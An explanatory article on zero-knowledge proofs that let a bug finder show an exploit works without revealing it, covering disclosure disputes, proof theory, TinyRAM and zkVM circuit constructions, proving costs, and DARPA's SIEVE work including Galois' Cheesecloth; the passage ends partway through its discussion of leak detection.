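# Zero-knowledge proofs of possessing a working exploit or attack

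## What a proof of a working exploit claims

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff worked out the idea in the 1980s. Someone who has found a way to break a program could use such a proof to show that the attack works while keeping the method secret. The first demonstrations date from 2021, according to *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021), an announcement from DARPA, the US military research agency that funded them. In 2026 Google published such a proof instead of the details of a quantum attack.

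A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker might be able to use. An exploit is a specific input or procedure that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden effect, such as opening a lock without the key.

### The disclosure problem

Publishing an exploit gives it to attackers along with everyone else. On 3 April 2026, an anonymous researcher who goes by Chaotic Eclipse posted an exploit against Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, after claiming that a report to Microsoft had achieved nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 14 April, and two days later the researcher posted two more exploits, according to Help Net Security's *Researcher drops two more Microsoft Defender zero-days* (2026). The security firm Huntress told The Hacker News (2026) that attackers were soon using all three. In June, another anonymous researcher released exploits for at least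 15 products without warning their makers, and attackers began using at least two of the exploits, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026).

Telling only the vendor is also risky. DARPA's announcement describes software makers who frequently ignore such reports or dangerously delay the fix. The finder may also go unpaid, even if the vendor runs a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for reports of flaws. TechSpot's *AMD changes rules, denies researcher $10,000 bounty* (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD took 124 days to patch one flaw and then denied its finder a $10,000 reward. *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the company had changed its disclosure rules retroactively.

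Vendors worry that finders oversell what they have, and finders worry that vendors will lower the reward once they have seen the exploit. The usual remedy, according to *Efficient Proofs of Software Exploitability for Real-world Processors* (Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues, 2023), is a video. The bounty programme names something that should be impossible, such as launching the calculator, and the finder records the screen while doing it. But anyone can edit a video, and a recording cannot prove that the machine was running the software in question. Bugcrowd's *Reporting a Bug* still asks finders for screenshots or videos as evidence. According to *How is the bounty reward determined?*, GitHub accepts videos only alongside written steps for reproducing the bug. Written steps can show that the exploit is real, but a finder who provides them has handed over the exploit and lost any leverage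 over the payment.

In the scheme Green and colleagues imagine, the vendor could check a cryptographic proof that the exploit works, put the reward in escrow, and only then receive the exploit. If the vendor refused to deal, the finder could publish the proof to warn users without giving attackers the method. The vendor could no longer use doubt about whether the exploit exists as an excuse, though the proof wouldn't oblige it to pay or patch.

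### The claim, written out

The proofs in this field make some version of a single claim:

> I know *w* such that program *P*, run on *w* for at most *T* steps, ends in a state where predicate *V* is true.

The verifier checks a public statement made up of the program, a predicate V and a step bound T. The predicate is a precise yes-or-no test for whether a run counts as a successful attack. Only the witness w, here the exploit itself, is secret. If P(w, t) is the state of the program after t steps on input w, the prover claims to know a w with V(P(w, t)) = 1 for some t ≤ T. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for proving bugs in C and similar languages, uses nearly the same formula. In it, a program and a secret starting memory demonstrate a vulnerability in T steps if, at the end, the run is valid and a vulnerability flag is true.

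A ten-line program is enough to fill in the letters:

```c
#include <stdio.h>
struct { char name[8]; char admin; } s;
int main(void) {
    int c, i = 0;
    while ((c = getchar()) != '\n')
        s.name[i++] = c;
    if (s.admin)
        puts("door open");
    return 0;
}
```

The program reads a line of input into `name`, which has room for eight characters. The door should never open, because `admin` starts at zero and the program never assigns it another value. However, line 6 doesn't check the input's length, and `admin` comes directly after `name` in memory. A ninth character therefore goes into `admin`, an error called a buffer overflow, and any nonzero value there opens the door.

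For the public statement, let P be this program, let V be true once the program has printed "door open", and let T be 30, counting each executed line of `main` as one step. Nine letter A's and the Enter key will do as a witness, and that run takes 23 steps. Had the finder published T = 20, the statement would have been false, because no input opens the door that quickly. (Real systems count processor steps, and turning a run into something provable is a considerable job of its own.)

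What the proof establishes depends on V. Suppose the finder had chosen "line 6 has written past the end of `name`". An input of nine characters ending in a zero byte would pass that test without opening the door, so the finder would have proved a vulnerability but not an exploit. Vendors care about the difference because automated testing turns up large numbers of bugs and, as Green and colleagues point out, few of them lead to exploits. A still worse choice would be "the program has finished", which almost any input satisfies. The proof would be cryptographically valid but meaningless. A bounty programme can prevent this by writing V into its offer. Otherwise the finder has to choose V and then argue, in ordinary language, that it describes something harmful.

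### What the verifier can rely on

Anyone who holds *w* can check the claim by running the program and observing the result. That puts the claim in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson proved that every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, so in principle exploits have been provable in zero knowledge since the 1980s. In practice the general method was "almost totally unusable", as the cryptographer Matthew Green puts it in *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2017), and most later work has gone into making it more efficient.

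A proof system has to be complete, meaning that an honest prover convinces the verifier of a true statement. It also has to be sound, meaning that a cheating prover has at most a tiny chance of getting a false statement accepted. Katz, in *ZK Proofs*, limits this chance to 2^−λ, where λ is a number the parties can make as large as they like. Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with realistic computing power, and cryptographers call these systems "arguments".

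The standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof is a cave, from *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children* (Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, 1990). The cave forks into two passages, and a hidden door that opens to magic words connects their far ends. Mick Ali wants to show a television reporter that he knows the words. He walks in alone and picks a passage. The reporter then comes to the fork, flips a coin and calls out which passage he should come out of. They repeat this forty times, and Mick comes out of the correct passage every time. Someone who didn't know the words would get each round right half the time, so their chance of passing all forty would be 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion.

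To show that the reporter learned nothing else, suppose a jealous competitor films an actor who does not know the words, throws away the half of the scenes that go wrong, and broadcasts forty good ones. No one can tell this tape from the genuine one, and the competitor made it without the secret, so the genuine tape cannot contain the secret. A protocol is zero-knowledge if an algorithm without the witness, called the simulator, could play the competitor's role and produce transcripts that look just like real ones. The simulator is allowed liberties that no real prover has, such as rewinding the verifier and trying again.

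A proof of a working exploit must also be a proof of knowledge, meaning it shows that the prover has an input that breaks the program. Most engineers would accept without proof that such an input exists for a large piece of software, so a vendor would pay for evidence that this particular finder has one. Formally, there must be an extractor, an algorithm that could recover the input, called the witness, from any successful prover if it could rewind that prover.

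Claus-Peter Schnorr's protocol, also from the 1980s, is a small example of both devices. Alice has published A = g^a mod p, where p is a large prime and g is a fixed number whose powers repeat after q steps. She wants to show that she knows a, which nobody can feasibly compute from A.

1. Alice picks a random k and sends R = g^k mod p.
2. Bob sends a random challenge c.
3. Alice answers with z = ac + k mod q, and Bob checks that g^z = A^c · R mod p.

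An extractor lets Alice finish, rewinds her to the end of step 1, and sends a different challenge c′, which gives it two answers that use the same k. Subtracting them gives a = (z − z′)/(c − c′) mod q, so a prover who can answer both challenges must in effect hold a. A simulator starts with c and z and computes R = g^z · A^(−c), which gives three numbers that pass Bob's check without using a. A proof of an exploit has the same parts, with the relation "P run on w satisfies V" in place of A = g^a.

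This simulator works only if Bob picks c honestly at random. Block (2026) counts roughly 24 notions of zero knowledge in a university lecture, *CS 594*, and remarks that people who use the term usually promise secrecy only against an honest verifier. A finder dealing with a vendor who would take the exploit without paying should probably ask which notion the proof satisfies.

### Live proofs and published ones

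The reporter in the cave was convinced because the reporter had flipped the coins. The court and the viewers at home could not rule out that Mick and the reporter had agreed on the forty calls in advance, since the tape would have looked the same. In general, an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who sent the challenges. Cuéllar and colleagues used an interactive protocol, which is fine for a private negotiation with a vendor. But if the vendor later denies everything, the finder has no proof that would convince anyone else.

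A public warning needs a non-interactive proof, a file that anyone can check at any time. Such proofs are usually made with the Fiat–Shamir method, which replaces the verifier's random challenges with the output of a hash function. A hash function turns any document into a short string that looks random and changes completely if a single character of the document changes. In Schnorr's protocol, Alice would compute c herself by hashing R, along with any message she wants to attach. She cannot choose R to suit the challenge, because changing R changes the challenge. Bob no longer picks anything, so a dishonest Bob is mostly no longer a concern.

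Alice gains the chance to retry. If she dislikes the challenge, she can discard R, draw another and hash again without anyone seeing the failed attempts, which is called grinding. Forty coin flips are plenty in front of a live reporter, because the first mistake exposes a cheat. If the flips came from a hash, a cheat would need about a trillion attempts, which ordinary computers can manage. Published proofs therefore need a much larger safety margin. Green's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* works through a case with 2^256 possible challenges, only one of which lets a cheat through. A prover who computes 2^50 hashes finds it with probability 2^−206. This calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is, and cryptographers have built contrived programs for which that simplification fails.

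Grinding can also weaken what a valid proof shows. Many systems shuffle the memory addresses of a program's parts so that an attacker has to guess them. The small processor that Green and colleagues modelled uses 16-bit random values, which allow only 65,536 arrangements. If a hash of the prover's own data picks the arrangement, a prover whose exploit works only once in 65,536 tries can keep altering the input until a favourable arrangement comes up. The published proof then shows only that the exploit works for some arrangement. In the interactive version, the prover commits to the input before the verifier supplies the randomness, so a success is evidence that the exploit works on average, if not every time.

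### Hashes without proofs

A hash commitment takes much less work than a proof, and people sometimes confuse the two. The finder writes up the exploit, publishes the hash of the document and keeps the document private. Good hash functions are collision-resistant, meaning that it is difficult to find two inputs with the same hash (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022, *State of the Art Report*), so the finder cannot swap in a different document later. Once the finder releases the document, anyone can hash it and confirm that it existed by the date the hash appeared.

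Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, has done this on a large scale. In April 2026 it published hashes for unpatched bugs that its models had found and promised to release the details once fixes were in place. By 2 November the public ledger held 7,349 entries (Anthropic, 2026). Each hash covers a file containing a description of the bug, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the demonstration code (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or first listed, so an outsider can rely only on the date the hash became public.

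Until the file is published, its hash is no evidence that the bug is real, because nobody can tell the hash of a mistaken report from the hash of a correct one. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2 per cent). Anthropic warns that the findings it reported without such a review may include false positives. A zero-knowledge proof would have failed for the mistaken reports, provided someone had first written a predicate for each program that defined what counts as a break.

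## How a program run becomes something that can be proved

Before 1986, the known zero-knowledge proofs covered only a few problems in number theory. *Proofs that Yield Nothing but their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1986) removed that limit with the general method mentioned earlier, which assumes that secure encryption exists. The method starts from the puzzle of colouring the dots of a diagram with three colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. In each round, the prover shuffles the colours, seals the colour of every dot and lets the verifier unseal two dots joined by a line. The verifier sees two different colours and, because of the shuffling, learns nothing else. A computer can translate any other NP claim into a diagram that has such a colouring exactly when the claim is true.

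The method is impractical because a cheating prover's colouring may have only one bad line, so the verifier needs many rounds to be likely to find it. With a million lines, it takes about 28 million rounds to reduce the cheat's chance of escaping detection to one in a trillion, and the prover has to seal every dot again in each round.

Later proof systems removed most of the repetition, but someone still has to translate the program into a form they accept. Most accept only circuits, which are fixed networks of simple operations called gates, while programmers write loops, branches and memory accesses. In *SNARKs for C*, Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues call this the problem of representation.

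The door program from the previous section shows why it is hard to turn a program into a circuit. Its `while` loop runs as many times as the secret input requires, but a circuit has a fixed number of gates. Its `if` can go either way, so the circuit needs gates for both outcomes. The worst problem is that `s.name[i++] = c` writes to an address that changes during the run, so nobody can wire the right memory cell in advance. The obvious fix is to give the circuit a fresh copy of the memory at every step. But a run of T steps can touch about T cells, so the circuit grows at least as fast as T² and needs a trillion gates or more for a million steps.

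### Checking a run that has already happened

In 2013 Ben-Sasson and colleagues found a practical way around this. They designed TinyRAM, an imaginary processor with a small set of simple instructions, and a compiler that translates a subset of C into those instructions. A TinyRAM program reads a public input and a secret one. The prover claims to know a secret input that makes the program reach its "accept" instruction within T steps. This is the claim from the previous section, with "accepts" as the predicate.

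The prover runs the program normally and records an execution trace. Each row of the trace gives the processor's state at one step: the number of the next instruction, the contents of the registers (the processor's few working slots) and a one-bit flag. The circuit then takes the trace as a secret input and checks it.

Checking a program run is much easier than executing it. Real processors devote a lot of hardware to fetching data early and predicting branches. A checker needs none of that hardware because the next row of the trace already contains the result. For a division, the prover supplies the result and the circuit checks it by multiplication.

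A small step circuit checks that the processor could have gone from each row of the execution trace to the next. The full circuit contains a copy of the step circuit for every step. Loops and branches are not a problem because the next row records whatever the program did next. For a 100-instruction program on a 16-bit TinyRAM with 16 registers, the step circuit has 708 gates.

But the step circuit takes every value read from memory on trust. A cheat could claim that the door program read a 1 from `admin` when nothing had ever written one there. To catch this, the prover supplies the trace a second time, sorted by memory address, with accesses to the same address in order of time. Each read now comes directly after the previous access to the same cell, so a circuit can check the whole memory by comparing neighbours:

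- If two neighbours have the same address, the second must be later, and if it is a read, it must return the value in the first.
- If the address changes, it must go up, and if the new entry is a read, it must return 0, because nothing has written to that cell yet.

This takes about 60 gates per step. The prover could still cheat by sorting a different list from the one the step circuits checked, so the circuit must also confirm that the two lists have the same entries. TinyRAM does this with a routing network, layers of switches that carry each entry from its place in one list to its place in the other. The prover supplies the switch settings, and the circuit checks that every entry arrives unchanged.

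For a run of T steps, the circuit for this configuration has 4·T·log₂T + 1116·T + 307 gates. A million steps therefore take roughly 1,200 gates each, or about 1.2 billion in total, compared with a trillion or more for the obvious method.

Proving was still slow. On a machine with 48 processor cores, proving a circuit of two million gates took just under 15 minutes. A circuit that size has room for about 1,700 steps, so the prover processed about two steps per second. The proof was only 780 bytes long, whatever the size of the circuit, and anyone could check it in under 50 milliseconds if the public input was short.

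### The product test

A short calculation can replace the routing network. Pack each memory access into a single number, and call the entries of the time-ordered list A₁ to A_ℓ and those of the sorted list B₁ to B_ℓ. The verifier picks a random number x, and the circuit tests whether

> ∏(A_i − x) = ∏(B_i − x)

All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime q, that is, in a field of size q. If the lists have the same entries, the two sides multiply the same factors in a different order and always agree. If the entries differ, subtracting one side from the other gives a nonzero polynomial in x of degree at most ℓ. It has at most ℓ roots, so a check at a random x misses the forgery with probability at most ℓ/q.

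Suppose `admin` is at address 8 and the last character of `name` is at address 7. In a harmless run, the start-up code writes 0 to `admin`, the loop stores a character with code 6 at address 7, and the `if` line reads `admin` and gets 0. Each access can be written as three digits, for address, time and value. (A real system also records whether the access was a read or a write.) In time order, the accesses are 810, 726, 830.

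A cheat without an exploit wants the `if` line to read 1, and changes the last entry to 831. In the sorted list, that read would come directly after a write of 0, which breaks the rule for neighbours, so the cheat changes the write there to 811. The cheat can't make the same change in the time-ordered list, because the step circuit would reject a start-up instruction that wrote 1. With q = 1009 and x = 720, the test gives:

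| Run | In order of time | Product | Sorted by address | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 810, 726, 830 | 90 × 6 × 110 = 878 | 726, 810, 830 | 6 × 90 × 110 = 878 |
| Forged | 810, 726, 831 | 90 × 6 × 111 = 409 | 726, 811, 831 | 6 × 91 × 111 = 66 |

The forgery would have passed only at x = 726 or x = 831, where both products are zero. Those are 2 values out of 1,009, within the limit of 3/1009. Real systems use far larger fields. *vRAM*, by Zhang, Genkin and colleagues, uses a 254-bit prime, which keeps the chance of error for a list of a million entries below one in 2^230.

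The prover has to commit to both lists before learning x. A cheating prover who knew that x would be 720 could type a character with code 0 instead of 6. Both lists would then contain the entry 720, both products would be zero, and the forged read would pass. In a published proof, x comes from a hash of the prover's commitments, and that hash has to cover everything that affects the check. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) describes six proof systems that left some of this data out of the hash.

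The product test takes one subtraction and one multiplication per entry in each list, so its gate count grows in proportion to T, while the routing network's grows as T·log T. At a million steps, routing takes about 80 gates per step and the product test takes a handful. For TinyRAM, this saves less than 7 per cent of the total, because the other checks take 1,116 gates per step. TinyRAM's routing needs relatively few gates because each entry travels through the network as a single number. In a circuit that works on individual bits, the switches have to move every bit separately, so the product test can save much more.

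The processor circuit that Green and colleagues built works on bits, and the error limit ℓ/q is useless in a field of size 2. They therefore convert each entry from bits into a number in a large field before multiplying. The whole test uses 380 AND gates and two multiplications per entry. Researchers are still trying to make memory checking more efficient. Ozdemir, Laufer and Boneh (2024) made proving up to 51.3 times faster for programs that work on stored memory the prover has already committed to.

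### What other designs make public

Most of TinyRAM's gates simulate a processor. *Verifying computations with state* (Braun, Feldman and colleagues, 2013) describes Pantry, which instead compiles a particular program directly into a circuit and supports memory and disk storage. Wahby, Setty and colleagues (2015) followed with Buffet, which supports memory and complicated control flow. Both perform better than TinyRAM, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, but they unroll each loop up to a limit that the prover has to publish, and that limit can reveal something about the bug. In the door program, a limit of nine passes through the `while` loop would direct an attacker to the ninth character.

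*Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture* (2015), by TinyRAM's designers Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, presents a circuit generator that requires only a limit on the running time. One circuit therefore serves every program that finishes within that limit. The program sits in the same memory as its data. This matters for exploits because many attacks insert instructions as data and then get the processor to execute them, which the original TinyRAM could not represent.

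A circuit that works for any program must include gates for every possible instruction at every step, even though only one instruction runs. Zhang and colleagues instead build the circuit after the run, so each step needs only the gates for the instruction that ran. But a verifier would then need a list of all T instructions, which is as long as the run itself. The prover therefore sorts the steps by type of instruction, uses the product test again to prove that the sorted list contains the same steps as the original, and publishes only how many times each type ran. This made the prover 9 to 30 times faster than the 2015 design and cut its memory use by a factor of 55 to 110. However, the counts reveal information about a hidden exploit. A verifier who learns that the run made 40 multiplications can rule out every path through the program that makes more or fewer.

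### Zero-knowledge virtual machines

A zero-knowledge virtual machine, or zkVM, is a ready-made product for this approach. Developers write ordinary code, usually in Rust, and compile it for RISC-V, an open standard instruction set that real chips also use. The two leading zkVMs are RISC Zero and SP1. According to *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026), 1,314 software projects use RISC Zero and 1,003 use SP1, though SP1 has more projects in production (149 to 108).

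To prove an exploit this way, a finder would write a program that runs the target on a secret input, evaluates the predicate and outputs the result. The door program could be compiled directly for RISC-V. Software that exists only as machine code for another processor would need an emulator inside the zkVM, which would take many RISC-V steps to run each original instruction. In both cases, the proof is about the compiled program, so if the compiler makes an error, the proof may not establish what the source code appears to mean.

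According to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026), the zkVM runs the program and records a trace with one row per instruction. Polynomial equations, hundreds of thousands of them in a production system, then relate the rows to one another. For an addition, the equations require the result register to equal the sum of the two source registers modulo 2³².

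The proof system calculates modulo a prime, so its arithmetic differs from a processor's. On a 32-bit processor, adding 1 to 4,294,967,295 gives 0, but modulo a prime it generally doesn't. The equations describing the run therefore have to reproduce the processor's behaviour, typically by splitting each value into bytes and checking each byte against a table of the 256 permitted values. Any mistake in these equations can make it possible to forge proofs.

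To check memory, many zkVMs use a variant of the product test that adds fractions instead of multiplying factors: Σ 1/(A_i − x) = Σ 1/(B_i − x). Ceno, which OtterSec examined, still uses products.

A trace of many millions of rows is too large to prove in one piece, so zkVMs split it into shards, which different machines can prove at the same time. The equations must also ensure that each shard starts with the same register and memory contents that the previous shard ended with. The prover then combines the shard proofs by recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a circuit can check two proofs, and the prover can produce a single new proof that both checks passed. Repeating this in pairs reduces 64 shard proofs to one in six rounds.

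That last proof is usually a STARK, a type of proof built only from hash functions, and takes tens of kilobytes. Many systems then prove, in a more compact format, that they hold a valid STARK. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh, 2026) gives sizes of 128 to 192 bytes for Groth16, the most compact of these formats, and 480 to 624 bytes for PLONK.

### Speed and price

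*Unaligned Incentives* (2025) explains that proving takes more computation as the number of processor cycles rises, because every cycle adds a row to the trace. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the final Groth16 step takes roughly the same amount of computation for a short run as for a long one.

The number of cycles can be a poor guide to how long a program takes on an ordinary computer. In *Verifiable, Privacy-Preserving and Collaborative Multi-Objective Optimization with NSGA-II on Blockchain* (2026), calculating the quality of investment portfolios took 17 per cent of the time on a normal processor but 74 per cent of the zkVM's cycles. The zkVM had no hardware for fractional numbers, so it used many simpler instructions instead. In the same paper, one round of a standard test problem took 8.43 million cycles, about 5,000 times the number of steps in the 15-minute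 TinyRAM proof of 2013.

Compiler optimizations don't reliably make proving faster. *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance* (2025) measured proving times for RISC Zero and SP1 on an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On RISC Zero, standard optimizations made proving at least 2 per cent faster in 302 cases and at least 2 per cent slower in 241. Several test programs had to run on smaller inputs to keep proving feasible.

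A single figure for today's proving speed would be misleading. Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi and Taheri-Boshrooyeh note that the available studies of systems for proving Ethereum transactions don't test them on a common workload, and that the resources needed for proving vary sharply with the kind of computation.

The best-documented prices, which give a rough idea of what proving costs, come from rollups, services that process blockchain transactions in bulk and publish a proof that they did so correctly. *Towards Cost-Effective ZK-Rollups* (2025) prices a machine with eight NVIDIA L4 graphics processors at $1,000 a month. The machine proves a chunk of transactions in 1,593 seconds (about 61 cents, if it is always busy), combines chunks into a batch in 1,718 seconds (about 66 cents) and produces the final bundle in 518 seconds (about 20 cents). A machine with 96 processor cores and no graphics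 processors costs $2,839 a month and is slower at all three steps.

*Correctable Enrollment and One-Transaction Seed Proofs for Ethereum's Post-Quantum Migration* (2026) estimates that another fixed task, producing proofs covering 4.45 million Ethereum accounts, would take 54,000 machine-hours and cost $97,000 in the cheapest arrangement. That is about 44 seconds and two cents per account. Proving an exploit could cost far less or far more than any of these tasks, depending on how many cycles the target runs before it breaks.

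### Short proofs that are not secret

Despite the name, a zkVM's proof may not be zero-knowledge. It can be much shorter than the trace and still leak part of it. OtterSec notes that some of the systems it broke are tools for verifiable computing, which show that a computation was correct without fully hiding its inputs.

In the three-entry example, suppose the proof revealed the honest product, 878, and a vendor knew everything about the run except the code of the typed character. The vendor could try all ten digits and find that only 6 gives 878. To prevent this, the prover can add the same random dummy entry to both lists. This multiplies both products by the same random factor, so the test still works but the revealed product no longer identifies the character.

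A STARK contains values that the prover calculates from the secret trace at random points, and these values need random masking for the same reason. Masking takes extra work and is of little use to rollups, which publish their transactions anyway, but a finder needs it to keep an exploit secret.

The final compact proof can provide the secrecy that the STARK lacks. When the prover wraps a STARK in Groth16, the STARK becomes the witness for a new claim, that the prover holds a valid proof for this program and this output. Groth16 adds fresh randomness to each proof, so the verifier sees a few short values that reveal nothing about the STARK or the exploit.

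Wrapping a STARK in a Groth16 proof gives up two advantages of STARKs. Groth16 needs a trusted setup, a one-time ceremony that produces its public parameters, and anyone who kept the secret numbers from that ceremony could forge proofs. It also relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. Wrapping protects only what the finder publishes, so any unmasked STARKs from the earlier stages have to stay as private as the exploit. The machine that makes them has to stay private too, because the prover works directly on the secret input.

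## Laboratory proofs from source code: DARPA's SIEVE program

Blockchains need short proofs because many computers have to check each one. A finder who only wants to convince one vendor can send hundreds of gigabytes if necessary. In 2020 DARPA's Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE) program began funding research on larger proofs of more complicated claims. SIEVE's manager, Josh Baron, said in DARPA's announcement that earlier research had concentrated on making proofs fast to send and check, while defence applications involve highly complex statements. He told SC Media that *SNARKs for C*, the paper that introduced TinyRAM, had helped inspire the work.

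DARPA awarded $12.6 million to Galois, a research company in Portland, Oregon, on 17 April 2020. Later that month the agency announced an $8.5 million contract with Stealth Software Technologies in Los Angeles, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). SIEVE was to last four years. Its teams would turn real military questions into provable statements, build software to prove statements with billions of gates, and look for proofs that could withstand quantum computers.

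*Project Fromager*, Galois' announcement of its part in SIEVE, explains how the company hoped to reach that size. Proofs designed for cryptocurrencies are easy to send and check, but they make the prover do much more work. Galois planned to move some of the computation to the verifier so that the two parties together would finish sooner.

The first results came in April 2021. Galois took about eight minutes to convince another party that GRIT, a program that converts images for the Game Boy Advance, contained a known memory error. Galois's prototype could handle only some features of C. Trail of Bits, the other team in DARPA's announcement, worked on compiled programs for a small processor.

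Galois finished its SIEVE work in 2024. By then it had also used zero-knowledge proofs to check properties of a secret hardware design with General Electric, and to let Estonian drivers claim an electric-car subsidy without handing over their travel records, according to Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*. Its main tool for proving vulnerabilities was Cheesecloth.

### Bugs defined by hand

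A simple way to define a bug is to write a test for it into the program. In *Stacked Garbling for Disjunctive Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2020), Heath and Kolesnikov did this with C snippets of 30 to 50 lines, modelled on real code, some of it from operating systems. They added assertions by hand. An assertion is a condition that should always hold at a certain point in the program, such as "`i` is less than 8" just before line 6 of the door program. Each snippet outputs one bit showing whether any assertion failed, and the prover claims to know an input that makes one fail.

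To hide which snippet has the bug, the proof has to cover all of them. In the method that Heath and Kolesnikov improved, the verifier encrypts a circuit for the whole statement and sends it to the prover, so every extra snippet means more data. Their verifier instead encrypts a separate circuit for each snippet, adds the encrypted circuits together bit by bit, and sends only the sum, which is as long as the largest of them. The prover can rebuild every encrypted circuit except the one for the buggy snippet, so it subtracts the others from the sum to recover that one and runs it on the secret input. The verifier never learns which circuit the prover ran. This method reduces the data sent, but both parties still have to do the computing for every snippet.

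Heath and Kolesnikov's later system, BubbleRAM, added efficient memory and a way to switch between calculations on single bits and calculations on large numbers. Cuéllar and colleagues credit it with taking the first steps toward zero-knowledge proofs of vulnerabilities.

Hand-written assertions are awkward for a real disclosure. A single assertion placed at the bug would reveal it, so the finder would have to put assertions throughout the program. A general test for a class of bugs avoids this problem. Cheesecloth has one for memory errors and another for leaks of secret data.

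### From C to MicroRAM

Cheesecloth starts from LLVM code, an intermediate language that widely used compilers produce from C, C++ and Rust. It translates this code into instructions for MicroRAM, an imaginary processor modelled on TinyRAM, and builds a circuit that checks an execution trace step by step. MicroRAM has 64-bit registers and can address single bytes, which makes text easier to handle. The secret input is in memory from the start, so the program needs no steps to read it in.

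Real programs also depend on an operating system and libraries. Cheesecloth includes Picolibc, a small C library whose system calls the prover can publicly adapt. In the OpenSSL proof, for example, the function that normally reads from the network returns a recorded attack from secret memory. Where a program uses a feature that MicroRAM lacks, such as C++ exceptions, the compiler inserts a trap that invalidates any run that reaches it. The rest of the program compiles unchanged, but the verifier learns that the exploit doesn't rely on the missing feature.

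The verifier accepts only if, at the end of the run, MicroRAM's vulnerability flag is true and a second flag, which marks the run as invalid, is false. The second flag is needed because Cheesecloth lets the prover make some choices during the run, and a dishonest prover might try to use them to fake a bug.

### An allocator that the prover steers

To detect memory errors, Cheesecloth tracks which addresses are valid. At the start, only the addresses of the program's global variables are valid. The function `malloc`, which gives a program a block of memory, makes that block valid, and `free`, which returns the block, makes it invalid again. Any access to an invalid address sets the vulnerability flag. This catches programs that use memory before requesting it, use it after freeing it, free it twice, or access memory past the end of a block.

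The test can miss bugs because it checks whether an address is valid, not whether it is the right one for that access. In the door program, `admin` is a valid global variable, so Cheesecloth's memory test wouldn't detect the overflow that opens the door. The test can also miss a write that runs past the end of one `malloc` block into another valid block, or the use of a freed block after `malloc` has allocated the same memory again.

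Cheesecloth deals with this by letting the prover decide where `malloc` puts each block. An honest prover can leave invalid memory next to the block that overflows, so the error shows, but a dishonest prover could abuse this freedom by making two blocks overlap. Freeing one would then make part of the other invalid, so a harmless access would look like a bug.

To prevent this, Cuéllar and colleagues fix the possible blocks in advance. They divide the address space into 64 pools and cut pool *i* into regions of 2^*i* bytes. The first six bits of an address identify the pool and therefore the size of the region. Suppose a program asks for 8 bytes. `malloc` needs another 8 for its own records, so a 16-byte region from pool 4 will do. When the prover supplies an address, the program checks three things:

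- The region must be large enough for the request and the records.
- The address must be a multiple of the region's size. Regions of the same size therefore can't partly overlap, and regions of different sizes are in different pools.
- The region must not already be in use. `malloc` marks the last word of each region when it hands the region out, and a second attempt to mark the same word makes the run invalid.

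If any check fails, the circuit sets the invalid flag and the verifier rejects the proof.

Tracking the validity of every address would take many steps. But the prover knows in advance where the error will happen, so it commits to one secret address at the start of the run, and `malloc` and `free` track only that address. For any region that doesn't contain it, both functions finish in a fixed number of steps, however large the region is.

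Cuéllar and colleagues used this method on GRIT and on FFmpeg, a video tool that Chrome, Firefox and VLC use. GRIT assumes that images with 24 bits per pixel have no colour palette and reserves no space for one, but still copies the palette if the file contains one. Their image had a 12-byte palette, which GRIT wrote past the end of the memory block. Versions of FFmpeg before 1.1.2 used the height given in a GIF file, without checking it, to calculate where a buffer ended, so a crafted GIF could make them write outside the buffer.

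These proofs show that an input causes a memory error under some legal arrangement of memory. An ordinary allocator might arrange memory differently, and the same input might then have no noticeable effect. For GRIT, the researchers also tested the image on Linux, where the 12 bytes overwrote the allocator's records and triggered a failed assertion. This is evidence of a real error, but not of an exploit that gives an attacker control.

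### Data that must leak

A leak is harder to detect than a bad address because a stolen password looks like any other data as it leaves the server. Under the standard definition, a program leaks if two runs whose inputs differ only in their secret part produce different public outputs. A circuit that checked both runs would be about twice as large as one that checked a single run.

Security tools often avoid the second run by attaching labels to secret data and following them through the program. However, these labels usually show only that data may leak. Cuéllar and colleagues give this example:

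```c
bool always_true(bool secret) {
    if (secret) return secret;
    else return !secret;
}
```

The function returns true whatever the secret is, so its output reveals nothing. Many tools would still label the output as secret, because the program computed it from `secret`. A developer can tolerate a few such false alarms, but a vendor who receives a proof needs to know that the program does leak.

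Cheesecloth therefore uses four labels. The labels ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ mark data that definitely belongs to one of two owners. The label ⊥ marks data that no owner's secrets have influenced, and ⊤ marks data that can no longer be classified. Copying a labelled value, or moving it in or out of memory, keeps its label. Calculating with it produces a result labelled ⊤. Once the program has branched on a secret or written to an address that depends on one, everything it assigns afterwards also gets ⊤.

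The circuit reports a leak when data with label ℓ reaches an output that belongs to ℓ_c, provided that

> ℓ ≠ ⊤ and ℓ ⋢ ℓ_c

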